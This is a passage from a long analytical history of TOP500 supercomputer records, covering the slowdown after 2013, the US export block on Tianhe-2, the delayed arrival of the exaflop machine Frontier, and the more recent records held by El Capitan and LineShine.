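Supercomputers could also reach a petaflop without accelerators. TOP500's *November 2008* (2008) ranked Jaguar, a Cray machine at Oak Ridge that used only Opteron processors, second with 1.059 petaflops. Without Roadrunner, the first petaflop would have come five months later. The main advantage of accelerators was cost. The Next Platform puts Roadrunner's price at $140 million in 2023 dollars and Jaguar's at $215 million.

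Ordinary processors were also gaining cores. By June 2008, according to TOP500, 56 percent of the machines on its list used four-core chips, which sped up growth at every level of the ranking.

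## 2013 to 2016: Tianhe-2 and slower growth across the list

China's Tianhe-2 took first place in June 2013 with 33.86 petaflops and kept it until June 2016, the longest the TOP500 record had gone unbroken. Growth also slowed in the rest of the list, which had not happened during the Earth Simulator's lead.

China's National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-2 from 16,000 nodes, each with two Intel Xeon processors and three Intel Xeon Phi accelerators. It was 1.92 times as fast as the previous leader, Titan at Oak Ridge. If performance grows by a factor of 1.9 a year, an increase of that size takes ln 1.92 / ln 1.9, or about one year, so a new record was due by June 2014. Even at a factor of 1.55 a year, it should have taken only about a year and a half.

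The table uses the same line as the earlier sections, which grows by a factor of 1.9 a year from June 1993.

| List | Record (petaflops) | Line at 1.9 a year (petaflops) | Record as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2012 | 17.59 | 16.3 | 108 percent |
| June 2013 | 33.86 | 22.4 | 151 percent |
| Nov 2013 | 33.86 | 30.9 | 109 percent |
| June 2014 | 33.86 | 42.6 | 79 percent |
| Nov 2014 | 33.86 | 58.8 | 58 percent |
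| June 2015 | 33.86 | 81.0 | 42 percent |
| Nov 2015 | 33.86 | 112 | 30 percent |
| June 2016 | 93.01 | 154 | 60 percent |

By November 2015 the record was almost two years behind the line, compared with about one year at the end of the Earth Simulator's lead. Tianhe-2's successor, Sunway TaihuLight, nearly tripled the record but still left it nine months behind. The slower line used earlier, which grows by a factor of 1.75 a year, is no longer a useful test because the record had grown so quickly since 2002 that it stayed above this line throughout Tianhe-2's lead.

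Tianhe-2 appeared two years ahead of schedule, according to TOP500 (2013). If it had arrived on time, the record would have stayed at Titan's 17.59 petaflops until mid-2015 and then risen to 33.86 petaflops. The early arrival therefore lengthened the flat stretch, but it does not explain why the record was so far below the trend line in 2015.

No other machine came close to Tianhe-2's performance in those three years. Titan was still second in November 2015, so without Tianhe-2 the record would not have risen for three and a half years. In November 2014, eight of the ten fastest machines dated from 2011 or 2012, which TOP500 called unprecedented. The US Energy Department wanted a 300-petaflop machine, but ARN (2014) reported that it would not be running before 2017 and that Congress had not yet funded it.

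### Two breaks in the growth of the list

The table compares yearly growth during the two long leads. The figures for the second lead come from TOP500's announcements and Burt (2015), in *Supercomputing Trends*.

| Growth factor per year | June 2002 to June 2004 | June 2013 to Nov 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 machines | 1.91 | 1.29 |
| All except the record holder | 2.04 | 1.33 |
| Slowest machine on the list | 2.16 | 1.35 |

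While Tianhe-2 led, the rest of the list took about two and a half years to double in speed, compared with one year while the Earth Simulator led.

The speed of the slowest machine on the list had begun to grow more slowly much earlier. Strohmaier and colleagues fitted separate lines to this speed before and after 2008 and found that it grew by a factor of 1.91 a year in the first period and 1.55 in the second. At the lower rate, speed rises about a hundredfold in 11 years instead of a thousandfold. The average speed of all 500 machines kept to its old trend until 2013. According to Data Center Knowledge, Strohmaier said that growth slowed in every part of the list after June of that year.

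The average held up for five more years because the largest machines kept growing. Between June 2008 and June 2013 the record rose 33-fold, or by a factor of 2.0 a year. The largest machines supply much of the list's total speed, so their growth masked slower growth among the machines ranked below them. In June 2013 the record holder was almost 400 times as fast as the median machine. *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai, 2020) found that this was the widest gap in 26 years of lists.

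The 2013 break is sharp partly because of Tianhe-2. The list's total speed rose from 123 to 223 petaflops in the year to June 2013, a factor of 1.81. Without Tianhe-2, it would have grown by a factor of 1.54, already well below the old rate. So the slowdown was probably more gradual than the two dates suggest.

### Fewer additional processors

To find out what had changed in 2008, Strohmaier and colleagues split the speed of a machine into two parts:

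speed = number of sockets × speed per socket.

A socket is the place on a circuit board that holds one processor chip. The editors counted sockets rather than cores because by then one chip could contain a dozen or more cores.

They did not use the whole list for this calculation. From each edition they took only the new machines, so that old ones would not blur the changes in technology. They then removed every machine with vector processors, accelerators or the very simple processors of some early parallel computers, since one such chip is not comparable with an ordinary processor. The remaining machines gave these growth factors:

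| Growth factor per year | Until 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sockets per new machine | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| Speed per socket | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Product of the two | 1.87 | 1.55 |

The products are close to the 1.91 and 1.55 that the editors found for the slowest machine on the list. Speed per socket grew at the same rate throughout, because chipmakers added cores when they could no longer make each core much faster. The slowdown came entirely from slower growth in the number of sockets. If a typical new machine had 1,000 sockets in 2008, a typical new machine in 2014 would have had about 4,600 at the old rate but only 1,500 at the new one. It would therefore have been about a third as fast as the old trend implied.

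The calculation shows which part of the growth slowed, but not why buyers stopped adding processors. They might have run short of money, electricity or programs that could use more chips. The calculation is also of little use for understanding the record, because the sample excludes machines with accelerators. In November 2014 only 75 of the 500 machines had accelerators, but they included Tianhe-2, Titan and three others in the top ten.

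### Strohmaier's later explanation

In June 2019 Strohmaier gave a different explanation, attributing the 2008 break to the end of Dennard scaling and of rising clock speeds (The Next Platform, 2019). In his account, buyers had come to expect each new generation of processors to be much faster. When the gains shrank, companies, which own many of the slower machines on the list, postponed their next purchase or spent less on it.

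Strohmaier says government laboratories reacted later because their yearly budgets are fairly stable. If a new machine did not offer enough of an improvement, they could save for another year or two and buy a larger one. By 2013 they could no longer keep delaying purchases, partly because they also needed newer memory, networks and storage. The Next Platform adds that accelerators may have made up for some of the lost clock speed in the largest machines, a gain that buyers could get only once.

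The two explanations differ on the role of processors. In 2015 the editors attributed the slowdown mostly to smaller growth in the number of processors, not to the processors themselves, whose speed was still growing by a factor of 1.45 a year. In 2019 Strohmaier wrote that the original cause was in the processors. If the end of Dennard scaling had directly affected Linpack speeds, growth in speed per socket should have slowed after about 2005, and it did not.

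Both explanations can be right if buyers' own programs sped up less than Linpack did. Linpack divides easily among cores, but many commercial programs do not. If a new chip has eight cores instead of four, at the same clock speed, its Linpack speed roughly doubles. By Amdahl's law, a program that can divide only 80 percent of its work speeds up by a factor of (0.2 + 0.8/4) / (0.2 + 0.8/8) = 1.33. The owner of such a program has little reason to buy a new machine, and even less to buy one with more sockets.

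This would connect the end of Dennard scaling to the number of sockets, but it is still a guess about buyers, because neither account includes data on what they paid or why they waited. The power use of the record machines gives some support to the part about government laboratories. From Roadrunner in November 2008 to Tianhe-2, speed rose 31-fold, while power use rose sevenfold, from 2.5 to 17.8 megawatts. On a logarithmic scale, almost three-fifths of the growth came from using more electricity, compared with two-fifths between 2005 and 2008. Tianhe-2 was slightly less efficient than Titan, at 1.9 gigaflops per watt against 2.1. The largest machines did become much bigger between 2008 and 2013, as Strohmaier's account requires.

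### Power and money

Power use then stopped growing. TaihuLight used 15.3 megawatts, less than Tianhe-2. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues found in *Green HPC* (2024) that the leading machines' average electricity use hardly changed between 2014 and 2018.

Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, explains how electricity can limit growth. A centre that has reached the limit of its power supply must build a new facility, wait for more efficient chips or rent computing from a cloud company. Long before that point, every extra megawatt leaves less money for hardware.

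If power use stays constant, speed can grow only as fast as energy efficiency. Koomey reports in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* that the efficiency of the fastest machines doubled every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019, a factor of 1.39 a year. The record speed grew by a factor of 1.44 a year from November 2014 to November 2018, close to what efficiency gains alone would allow.

This does not prove that power was the limit, because a fixed budget would leave the same pattern. A buyer who can afford only the same number of chips as last time will also use about the same amount of power. Using more power was also possible. At TaihuLight's efficiency, a machine that reached the trend line in June 2016 would have needed about 25 megawatts, 40 percent more than Tianhe-2, and planners of exaflop machines were already assuming 20 to 30 megawatts.

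Some observers at first blamed the recession that began in 2007, since companies and governments cut their spending afterwards. The date fits the break at the bottom of the list, but growth did not recover with the economy, and the largest machines, which mostly depend on governments, grew rapidly in the years right after the recession. ARN suggested in 2014 that governments were spending less on research, which could help explain the second break, but it gave no figures.

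Spending forecasts suggest that a general shortage of money was not the main cause of the slowdown. Feldman reports that in 2017 Hyperion expected spending on supercomputer servers to grow by 5.8 percent a year, down from the 7.3 percent it had expected in 2012. Intersect360 lowered its forecast from 7.0 percent in 2010 to 4.7 percent, although the earlier figure covered more than servers. Reductions of about two percentage points are far too small to explain a fall in performance growth from 91 to 55 percent a year. However, these are forecasts rather than records of spending, and they all date from after 2008, so they are mainly relevant to the second break.

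### Older machines and the cloud

Machines also began to stay on the list longer. The last machine on the November 2014 list had ranked 422nd six months earlier, so only 78 had dropped off, the fewest in two decades and well below the earlier average of about 190. The Next Platform gives the average age of a machine on the list as 7.6 months historically and more than 15 months by 2013. But the editors' figures are inconsistent, since in 2015 they put the average age before the slowdown at 1.26 years (15 months), counting from installation.

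Feldman concludes that owners were almost certainly keeping their machines longer. The list alone cannot show this, because slower growth keeps a machine on the list longer even if owners replace their machines as often as before. A machine that enters at twice the speed of the slowest machine on the list drops off when the slowest speed has doubled. That takes 13 months at a growth factor of 1.9 a year, 19 months at 1.55 and 28 months at 1.35. The machine may keep running for years after it drops off. Benhari and colleagues put the typical working life at five to seven years.

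Better evidence comes from the buyers' side. A Berkeley Lab researcher said in an interview published by the lab that centres were already waiting longer between purchases, and linked this to the slowing of Moore's law. Longer waits would reduce growth while centres were switching to them. But once every centre replaces its machines every, say, six years instead of four, the delay stops growing, and performance across the list should grow at its old rate again, from a lower level. Longer lifetimes can therefore explain a pause better than a decade-long slowdown.

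ARN suggested in 2014 that demand for large machines had fallen because customers could rent computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. If so, the missing growth would have moved to data centres that mostly do not appear on the list. No source measures how much scientific work moved to the cloud, and cloud services were too new in 2008 to explain the first break.

Later, cloud and internet companies had the opposite effect, pushing slower scientific machines off the list and raising the speed needed to qualify. In June 2019 The Next Platform complained that a growing number of machines on the list belonged to cloud providers, internet companies and similar businesses that did no scientific computing on them and had run Linpack only to improve their countries' position. A reader commenting on the article put the number of machines owned by such businesses at 237. Without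 these machines, growth at the bottom of the list would have looked even weaker.

### The American export block

Tianhe-2 did most of its arithmetic on Intel chips, so the US government could delay its upgrade by restricting exports. On 18 February 2015 the Commerce Department added four Chinese institutions to its Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. They were the university that built Tianhe-2 and the supercomputing centres in Guangzhou, Tianjin and Changsha. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the university had used American chips in Tianhe-2 and the earlier Tianhe-1A. The government believed both machines had a role in "nuclear explosive activities", but the rule gave no evidence for this.

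Under the rule, officials would consider each licence application for the four institutions separately, but would normally refuse applications for the seven other names added that day, all in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. In practice, the rule kept Intel's newest accelerators out of Tianhe-2. *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (Feldman, 2016) dates the embargo on such chips to April 2015. Feldman writes that many people had expected new Xeon Phis to bring Tianhe-2 to around 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight was ready.

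A measured speed of 100 petaflops in November 2015 would have put the record at 90 percent of the trend line instead of 30 percent. But if the expected 100 petaflops was a peak speed, the upgraded machine might have reached only 61 petaflops on Linpack, or 55 percent of the line, because Tianhe-2 reached about 61 percent of its peak on that test. Its builders later replaced the Xeon Phis with a Chinese accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded Tianhe-2A reached 61.4 petaflops on Linpack.

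The block therefore probably lengthened the pause by at least half a year, but it did not start the pause. The record was already at 58 percent of the line in November 2014, three months before the rule took effect. The block also cannot explain why the rest of the list slowed, since it applied to only four institutions.

### Sunway TaihuLight

TaihuLight, at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, took the record in June 2016 with 93.01 petaflops. According to TOP500 (2016), all its processors were designed and made in China. Feldman says the embargo probably did not change the machine's timetable, because its designers had already planned to use Chinese chips. The same organisation had built a smaller machine, BlueLight, with an earlier chip from the same family in 2011. Feldman does think the embargo strengthened China's efforts to make such chips.

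TaihuLight's processor, the SW26010, had 260 cores and a peak of just over 3 teraflops, compared with 16 cores and about 140 gigaflops for BlueLight's. Its cores formed four groups, each with 64 for arithmetic and one to manage them, so a single chip served as both an ordinary processor and an accelerator. The cores ran at a modest 1.45 gigahertz. TaihuLight had 40,960 nodes with one chip each and reached 74 percent of its 125-petaflop peak.

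TaihuLight raised the record with 14 percent less electricity than Tianhe-2 and about half as many chips. Tianhe-2 had 80,000, counting both processors and accelerators. Measured speed per chip rose 5.4-fold between the two machines, or by a factor of 1.75 a year. If power or the number of chips had been the only limit on the record, a machine with better chips could have ended the pause whenever someone was ready to build one.

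The designers saved power and money by giving the chips little memory. TaihuLight had 1.3 petabytes in total, slightly less than Japan's K computer, which was about a ninth as fast on Linpack. Each core had only 64 kilobytes of fast storage for data, which programmers had to manage themselves. This design slows many scientific programs more than it slows Linpack. Still, two programs sustained 30 to 40 petaflops, and Dongarra, one of the TOP500's editors, concluded that TaihuLight was not "just a stunt machine".

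The project reportedly cost 1.8 billion yuan ($270 million), including the building, research and software (DatacenterDynamics, *China's Sunway TaihuLight named world's most powerful computer, uses homegrown tech*). The national government, the province of Jiangsu and the city of Wuxi shared the cost. In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) added the Wuxi centre to the Entity List too, along with Sunway Microelectronics.

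### Did growth return to its old rate?

Benhari and colleagues compare lists four years apart. The yearly factors in the table follow from their totals.

| November to November | Rise in the record | Per year | Rise in the total for all 500 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2014 | 13.2-fold | 1.91 | 7.07-fold | 1.63 |
| 2014 to 2018 | 4.24-fold | 1.44 | 4.58-fold | 1.46 |
| 2018 to 2022 | 7.68-fold | 1.66 | 3.44-fold | 1.36 |

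Growth in the record speed partly recovered after 2018, but growth across the whole list slowed further. The list's total speed rose 15.8-fold over the eight years from 2014, or by a factor of 1.41 a year, which is a doubling every two years. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) also finds a clear break in 2013, with growth matching Moore's law since then. The number of new machines has settled at about 100 a year since 2020, down from about 380 before 2012.

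Koomey and his co-authors found that the speed of the most powerful machines doubled every 0.97 years from 2002 to 2009 and every 2.34 years after that, according to The Next Platform's *The Supercomputing Efficiency Curve Bends In The Right Direction*. This does not show that the record slowed as early as 2009, rather than in 2013, because their second period combines four years of fast growth with six slower ones. Their later rate is also equivalent to growth by a factor of 1.34 a year, while the record grew by a factor of 1.56 a year from November 2009 to November 2019. The likely reason for the difference is that they assign each machine to the year it began operating, so years without a new record holder lower their trend line, whereas the record never falls.

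Comparisons with Moore's law can be just as confusing, because they depend on the starting year. Sim and colleagues put the record of late 2018 at 18 times the Moore's law prediction, but The Next Platform calculated in June 2019 that the record was less than a third of the prediction. Both assume a doubling every 18 months, but Sim and colleagues start their line at the CM-5 in 1993, while The Next Platform's line in effect starts in June 2013. The Next Platform expected nearly 500 petaflops for the record and 4 exaflops for the whole list in 2019. Dividing by 16 to remove six years of growth gives about 31 and 250 petaflops, close to the actual values in June 2013. The record was far above Moore's law in 2013 because of twenty years of faster growth, and it has since lost part of that lead.

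LineShine set the latest record in June 2026, at 65 times the speed of Tianhe-2. The record had therefore grown by an average factor of 1.38 a year since June 2013. At the earlier factor of 1.9 a year, it would have grown about 4,200-fold. The record's three-year pause after June 2013 was the start of a lasting slowdown.

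## 2016 to 2022: the late arrival of the exaflop machine

In June 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine on the list to pass an exaflop. TOP500's *June 2022* (2022) gives its measured speed as 1.102 exaflops. In 2007 American officials had hoped for such a machine by 2015, and in 2010 they were planning one for 2018.

The 2015 date was far ahead of the trend. Roadrunner passed a petaflop in 2008, so reaching an exaflop by 2015 would have required thousandfold growth in seven years, or a factor of 2.7 a year. The trend line used in the earlier sections, which grows by a factor of 1.9 a year from June 1993, reaches an exaflop in spring 2019. Kogge and Dally (2022), in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, extended a similar line and got a date of 2018. About half of the seven-year delay therefore came from an unrealistic goal, and half from slower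 growth after 2013.

### The 2008 study

In 2007 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, asked Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, what it would take to build an exaflop machine by 2015 that used no more than 20 megawatts and fitted into 500 racks. His panel of experts concluded that nobody could build a practical machine of this kind by 2015, and perhaps not in the foreseeable future (Kogge, 2011, *The Tops in Flops*).

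The power limit determines how efficient the machine has to be:

10^18 operations per second / 20,000,000 watts = 50 gigaflops per watt.

A watt is one joule per second, so this leaves 20 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule, for each operation. That has to cover memory and the network as well as the arithmetic. JASON's *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013), a report by scientists who advise the US government, gives the rule that at an exaflop, every picojoule per operation requires one megawatt.

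| Machine or design | Gigaflops per watt | Power for one exaflop (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner, Nov 2008 | 0.445 | 2,250 |
| Summit, 2018 | 14.7 | 68 |
| The panel's own design for 2015 | 14.9 | 67 |
| DARPA's limit | 50 | 20 |
| Frontier, June 2022 | 52.2 | 19 |

To meet the limit, engineers had to make machines 112 times as efficient as Roadrunner. Doing that by 2015 would have meant nearly doubling efficiency every year.

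Other estimates of the power needed with existing technology are all at least 30 times the limit. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing’s Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021) gives the 2008 figure as more than 600 megawatts. *The Opportunities and Challenges of Exascale Computing* (Ashby, Beckman and colleagues, 2010) puts it at more than a gigawatt. Kogge calculated that a hundred copies of Blue Waters, the Illinois machine then under construction, would need 1.5 gigawatts.

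Most of this energy goes into moving data. According to Kogge, the arithmetic took about 70 picojoules per operation at the time of the study, and engineers could probably reduce that to 5 to 10 within a decade. But each operation takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, so the machine has to move almost 200 bits, often several times and between distant chips. Kogge expected a conventional design to use a total of 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation in 2015. By JASON's rule, an exaflop machine would then need 1 to 10 gigawatts.

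The panel therefore started a new design from scratch. William Dally, then at Stanford, designed a chip with 742 simple cores, each with four arithmetic units running at 1.5 gigahertz, for a peak of 742 × 4 × 1.5 = 4,452 gigaflops. With 12 chips on a board and 32 boards in a rack, 583 racks would reach an exaflop. Even with the chips running at only 0.5 volts to save power, the machine would use 67 megawatts. Kogge considered this figure optimistic because it depended on programs rarely needing data from distant memory. A later study put the power closer to 500 megawatts.

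### Memory, failures and a billion operations at once

Designers liked to give a supercomputer one byte of memory for every FLOPS. JASON calculated that this much memory for an exaflop machine would cost $5 billion at 2013 prices, when the Energy Department typically spent $100 million to $200 million on a large machine. Dally's design had only 3.6 petabytes, or 0.0036 bytes per FLOPS. JASON also estimated that fetching one 64-bit number from memory for every operation would take 1.3 gigawatts with the technology of the time and still 320 megawatts in 2020.

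Failures become more frequent as machines grow. Kogge's panel expected more than 4 million chips, and if each failed on average once in 400 years, one would fail about every 53 minutes. Long calculations survive failures by regularly saving a copy of the memory, called a checkpoint, and restarting from the last one. If saving a checkpoint takes longer than the usual time between failures, the calculation hardly advances. JASON roughly projected tens of minutes between interruptions unless engineers made a determined effort to prevent them.

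Because clock speeds had stopped rising at a few gigahertz, an exaflop machine also had to do about a billion operations at once. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, the largest program on record in 2009 did about 100,000 at once.

Frontier's designers dealt with much of this by using fewer, larger chips. The machine has 74 cabinets of 128 nodes, and each node has four graphics processors, for a total of 37,888. Each graphics processor does 1,000 to 10,000 operations at once, so programmers only have to divide their work among the processors. Memory stacked beside each processor moves data about ten times as fast as before. Storage inside the nodes cuts checkpoint time from minutes to seconds, so the machine can tolerate more frequent failures.

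Kogge and Dally concluded in 2022 that their panel had been right about the importance of memory and data movement, but wrong to think that failures might stop the project. The panel had also not foreseen the combination of ordinary processors with accelerators. Its design had so many small nodes that connecting them would have used too much power.

Kogge and Dally found that, relative to speed, the record machines' memory capacity had fallen more than tenfold since 2008 and their memory bandwidth more than threefold. In their view, Frontier met the 2008 goals for programs dominated by arithmetic, but not for those that depend on memory.

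### How the date slipped

Kogge (2009), in *Exascale Computing*, put the earliest date for reaching an exaflop by gradual improvement at around 2020. The Energy Department nevertheless chose 2018 as its target. *A decadal DOE plan for providing exascale applications and technologies for DOE* (Stevens, White and colleagues, 2010) called for a machine with a peak of 200 petaflops in 2015, using 15 megawatts, and an exaflop machine in 2018, using 20 megawatts. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, from the same period, set a cost limit of $200 million for the exaflop machine.

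Funding for an exaflop machine came slowly. *The Road to Exascale* (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, 2021) describes several alliances of national laboratories that formed and dissolved around 2010 without getting a programme started. The US Department of Energy began paying chip and computer makers for the necessary research in 2012, and over eight years it gave six companies more than $300 million. A larger project to prepare software followed in 2016. In 2018, when the first machine should have arrived, the department announced that it would spend up to $1.8 billion on the hardware.

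By 2013 the target date was 2020. JASON thought that an exaflop of peak speed within 20 megawatts was feasible in six to ten years, but that such a machine would have too little memory for many of the department's programs. It expected no significant harm to national security if the machine came after 2020, and recommended building smaller machines with better memory first. The target then moved again, to 2023, a delay that CIO's *U.S. wants 50x gain in solving science problems* attributes to power, programming and reliability.

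Officials also changed their goal. Slides by Messina (2016) give it as solving scientific problems 50 times as fast as the 20-petaflop machines of the time, within a power limit of 20 to 30 megawatts. A machine built only to score an exaflop on Linpack would not have met that goal.

### Summit and Fugaku

The 200-petaflop machine planned for 2015 arrived three years late. *DOE Aims for 200 Petaflops in 2018* (Feldman, 2016) names the machine as Summit and reports that Oak Ridge expected to install it in 2018. Each of its nodes had two IBM processors and six Nvidia accelerators. In June 2018, Summit took the record from Sunway TaihuLight with 122.3 petaflops, only 1.31 times the previous record, set two years earlier. Summit improved to 148.6 petaflops the next year.

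Kogge and Dally say Summit could have been an exascale machine. It was about as efficient as Dally's design, so a version 6.7 times as large would have reached roughly an exaflop in 2018, using 67 megawatts. Al Geist of Oak Ridge estimated electricity at about $1 million per megawatt per year, so the bill would have been about $67 million a year instead of $20 million. The hardware would have been a bigger obstacle, costing between $670 million and $1.3 billion if Summit's own cost fell within JASON's usual range. An exaflop machine was therefore technically possible in 2018, but it would have cost far more than the department had planned to spend.

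Japan's Fugaku, at the RIKEN research centre in Kobe, took the record in June 2020 with 416 petaflops and later reached 442. It used general-purpose processors and no accelerators. Fugaku was three times as fast as Summit but no more efficient, so it used three times as much electricity, about 30 megawatts. This was more than the American plan of 2010 would have allowed.

### Aurora and Frontier

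The Energy Department had ordered another large machine for 2018, Aurora, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Intel won the contract in 2015 with a design with a peak of 180 petaflops and a new generation of the Xeon Phi, the accelerator in Tianhe-2. In 2017 Intel abandoned that chip, and the department replaced the order with one for an exaflop machine due in 2021. In July 2020 Intel announced that the 7-nanometre manufacturing process it had planned to use for Aurora's new accelerators was about a year behind its internal target.

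Aurora's expected delivery date was pushed back repeatedly. In October 2020, insideHPC's *Getting to Exascale* reported that the US Department of Energy's three exaflop machines, Aurora, Frontier and El Capitan, would arrive from 2021 onwards. By mid-2022, World Nuclear News' *US supercomputer breaks exascale barrier* gave late 2022 as the date for Aurora, which was by then a 2-exaflop design. Aurora passed an exaflop on Linpack in 2024.

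Aurora's troubles did not delay the record by much. The 2018 version would have had little effect on it, because its planned peak speed was lower than Summit's. If the exaflop version had been ready in 2021, the first exaflop machine would have been listed at most a year earlier.

Frontier's builders needed 60 million parts during the pandemic, and insideHPC's *Getting to Exascale Day 2022 with an Exascale System Wasn't Easy* (2022) reports that staff spent hundreds of hours on the phone with suppliers. The shortages were often of parts other than processors. Installation was under way by October 2021, and Oak Ridge was still testing the machine when it took the record, running at about two-thirds of its peak speed.

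### A slowdown with steps

From June 2013 to June 2022 the record rose 32.5-fold, or by a factor of 1.47 a year. The table compares the record with the earlier line, which rises by a factor of 1.9 a year, and with a line joining Tianhe-2 to Frontier.

| List | Record (petaflops) | Line at 1.9 a year | Record as a share of it | Line at 1.47 a year | Record as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
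| June 2013 | 33.86 | 22.4 | 151 percent | 33.9 | 100 percent |
| Nov 2015 | 33.86 | 112 | 30 percent | 89 | 38 percent |
| June 2016 | 93.01 | 154 | 60 percent | 108 | 86 percent |
| Nov 2017 | 93.01 | 403 | 23 percent | 193 | 48 percent |
| June 2018 | 122.3 | 556 | 22 percent | 234 | 52 percent |
| Nov 2019 | 148.6 | 1,455 | 10 percent | 419 | 35 percent |
| June 2020 | 416 | 2,006 | 21 percent | 508 | 82 percent |
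| Nov 2021 | 442 | 5,254 | 8 percent | 908 | 49 percent |
| June 2022 | 1,102 | 7,242 | 15 percent | 1,102 | 100 percent |

The record fell increasingly behind the faster line. TaihuLight, Fugaku and Frontier each recovered some of the loss, but Summit's improvement was too small to recover any. Even Frontier arrived almost three years later than the faster line implied. The record had no lasting shortfall against the slower line, but it rose in steps and dipped below the line between them. Some of these dips are unavoidable because the line joins two machines that had just set records, so the record falls below it whenever no new machine raises it.

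Because the record rose in steps, its growth rate was hard to judge at the time. Between June 2016 and November 2019 the record grew by a factor of only 1.14 a year, slow enough to suggest that growth had almost stopped. Over the next two and a half years it grew by a factor of 2.23 a year, faster than the old trend. Frontier was more than seven times as fast as Summit, which was only four years older, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer debuts as world’s fastest, breaking exascale barrier*.

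Electricity use explains most of the slowdown. The table divides the growth of the record machines between electricity use and efficiency.

| Growth factor per year | Nov 2008 to June 2013 | June 2013 to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Speed per watt | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| Measured speed | 2.14 | 1.47 |

Energy efficiency grew about as fast after 2013 as before, but the record machines' power use grew little. Frontier used about 21 megawatts, compared with 17.8 for Tianhe-2. Tianhe-2 was less efficient than Titan, the previous record holder, so starting the second period with Tianhe-2 makes later efficiency growth look faster. If the period starts with Titan instead, the slower growth in power use still accounts for about four-fifths of the slowdown in performance growth.

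The power limit also makes 2022 look like a reasonable date. Koomey found that efficiency doubled every 2.1 years. At that rate, the 112-fold improvement from Roadrunner to 50 gigaflops per watt would have taken 14.3 years, until early 2023.

The effect of the government's research money is less clear. Geist credits it with bringing the power down to 20 megawatts, but he also says reaching an exaflop took "very incremental steps" and none of the exotic technology the 2008 panel had considered. Efficiency grew by a factor of 1.47 a year from Roadrunner to Titan, 1.38 from Titan to Summit and 1.44 from Summit to Frontier. Growth did not visibly accelerate after the payments began in 2012, although without them it might have slowed as chips became harder to improve.

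### Two unlisted Chinese machines

China may have passed an exaflop a year before Frontier. Reports in 2021 named OceanLight (a successor to TaihuLight) and Tianhe-3 (a successor to Tianhe-2). Their owners never submitted either machine to the TOP500. Tom's Hardware's *AMD-Powered Frontier Supercomputer Breaks the Exascale Barrier, Now Fastest in the World* attributes this to political tensions between China and the United States.

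The best public evidence is an entry for the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, in which a Chinese team simulated a quantum computer on the new Sunway machine and sustained 1.2 exaflops. The result makes it very likely that a huge machine existed, but the team used 32-bit arithmetic, and Linpack requires 64-bit. Tom's Hardware notes doubts about whether the Chinese machines could reach an exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic. Lower precision can raise a score greatly. TOP500 lists Frontier at 6.86 exaflops on HPL-AI, a version of Linpack that allows lower precision, which is six times its ordinary Linpack speed. Tianhe-3 has no comparable published result, so the evidence for it is weaker still.

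If one of them had scored exactly one exaflop in time for the June 2021 list, Fugaku would have held the record for one year instead of two, and the record would have grown by a factor of 1.53 a year since June 2013. A year later, Frontier would have raised the record by only 10 percent, so the growth factor from June 2013 to June 2022 would still be 1.47 a year. The slowdown would also remain, because the trend line, which grows by a factor of 1.9 a year, had reached 3.8 exaflops by June 2021.

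## 2022 to 2026: scientific supercomputers slow while AI data centres grow

The TOP500 performance record has only doubled since Frontier passed an exaflop. It rose from 1.102 exaflops in June 2022 to 1.742 with El Capitan in November 2024 and 2.198 with LineShine in June 2026. The record grew by a factor of 1.19 a year over this period, compared with 1.47 over the previous nine years. The performance of the leading AI computers grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025, but few of these computers appear on the TOP500 list.

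The table extends the line that joins Tianhe-2 to Frontier, which grows by a factor of 1.47 a year.

| List | Record holder | Record (exaflops) | Line at 1.47 a year (exaflops) | Record as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.102 | 1.10 | 100 percent |
| Nov 2023 | Frontier | 1.194 | 1.96 | 61 percent |
| Nov 2024 | El Capitan | 1.742 | 2.89 | 60 percent |
| Nov 2025 | El Capitan | 1.809 | 4.24 | 43 percent |
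| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.198 | 5.15 | 43 percent |
| Nov 2026 | LineShine | 2.198 | 6.24 | 35 percent |

The record had fallen this far below the line before, to 38 percent of the line's value in November 2015 and 35 percent in November 2019. Both times, a machine nearly three times as fast as the old leader soon made up most of the loss. The low share in November 2026 therefore does not prove that growth has slowed again. However, returning to the line now would take a similar jump, by a factor of 2.8, and El Capitan and LineShine raised the record by factors of only about 1.45 and 1.22.

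### El Capitan and LineShine

El Capitan, at the Livermore laboratory, runs simulations for the US nuclear weapons programme. Its AMD chips combine ordinary processor cores and an accelerator in one package. Its recorded speed rose slightly in 2025 because the laboratory measured it again, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025).

LineShine has no accelerators. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, worked out in *ISC'26 recap* (2026) how its LX2 processor reaches its speed. The processor has 304 cores, each able to finish 128 operations per cycle at 1.55 gigahertz, for a peak of 304 × 128 × 1.55 ≈ 60,300 gigaflops, or 60.3 teraflops. That is about 20 times the peak of the processor in Sunway TaihuLight, the last Chinese record holder. LineShine has 45,360 LX2 processors, with 13.8 million cores in total.

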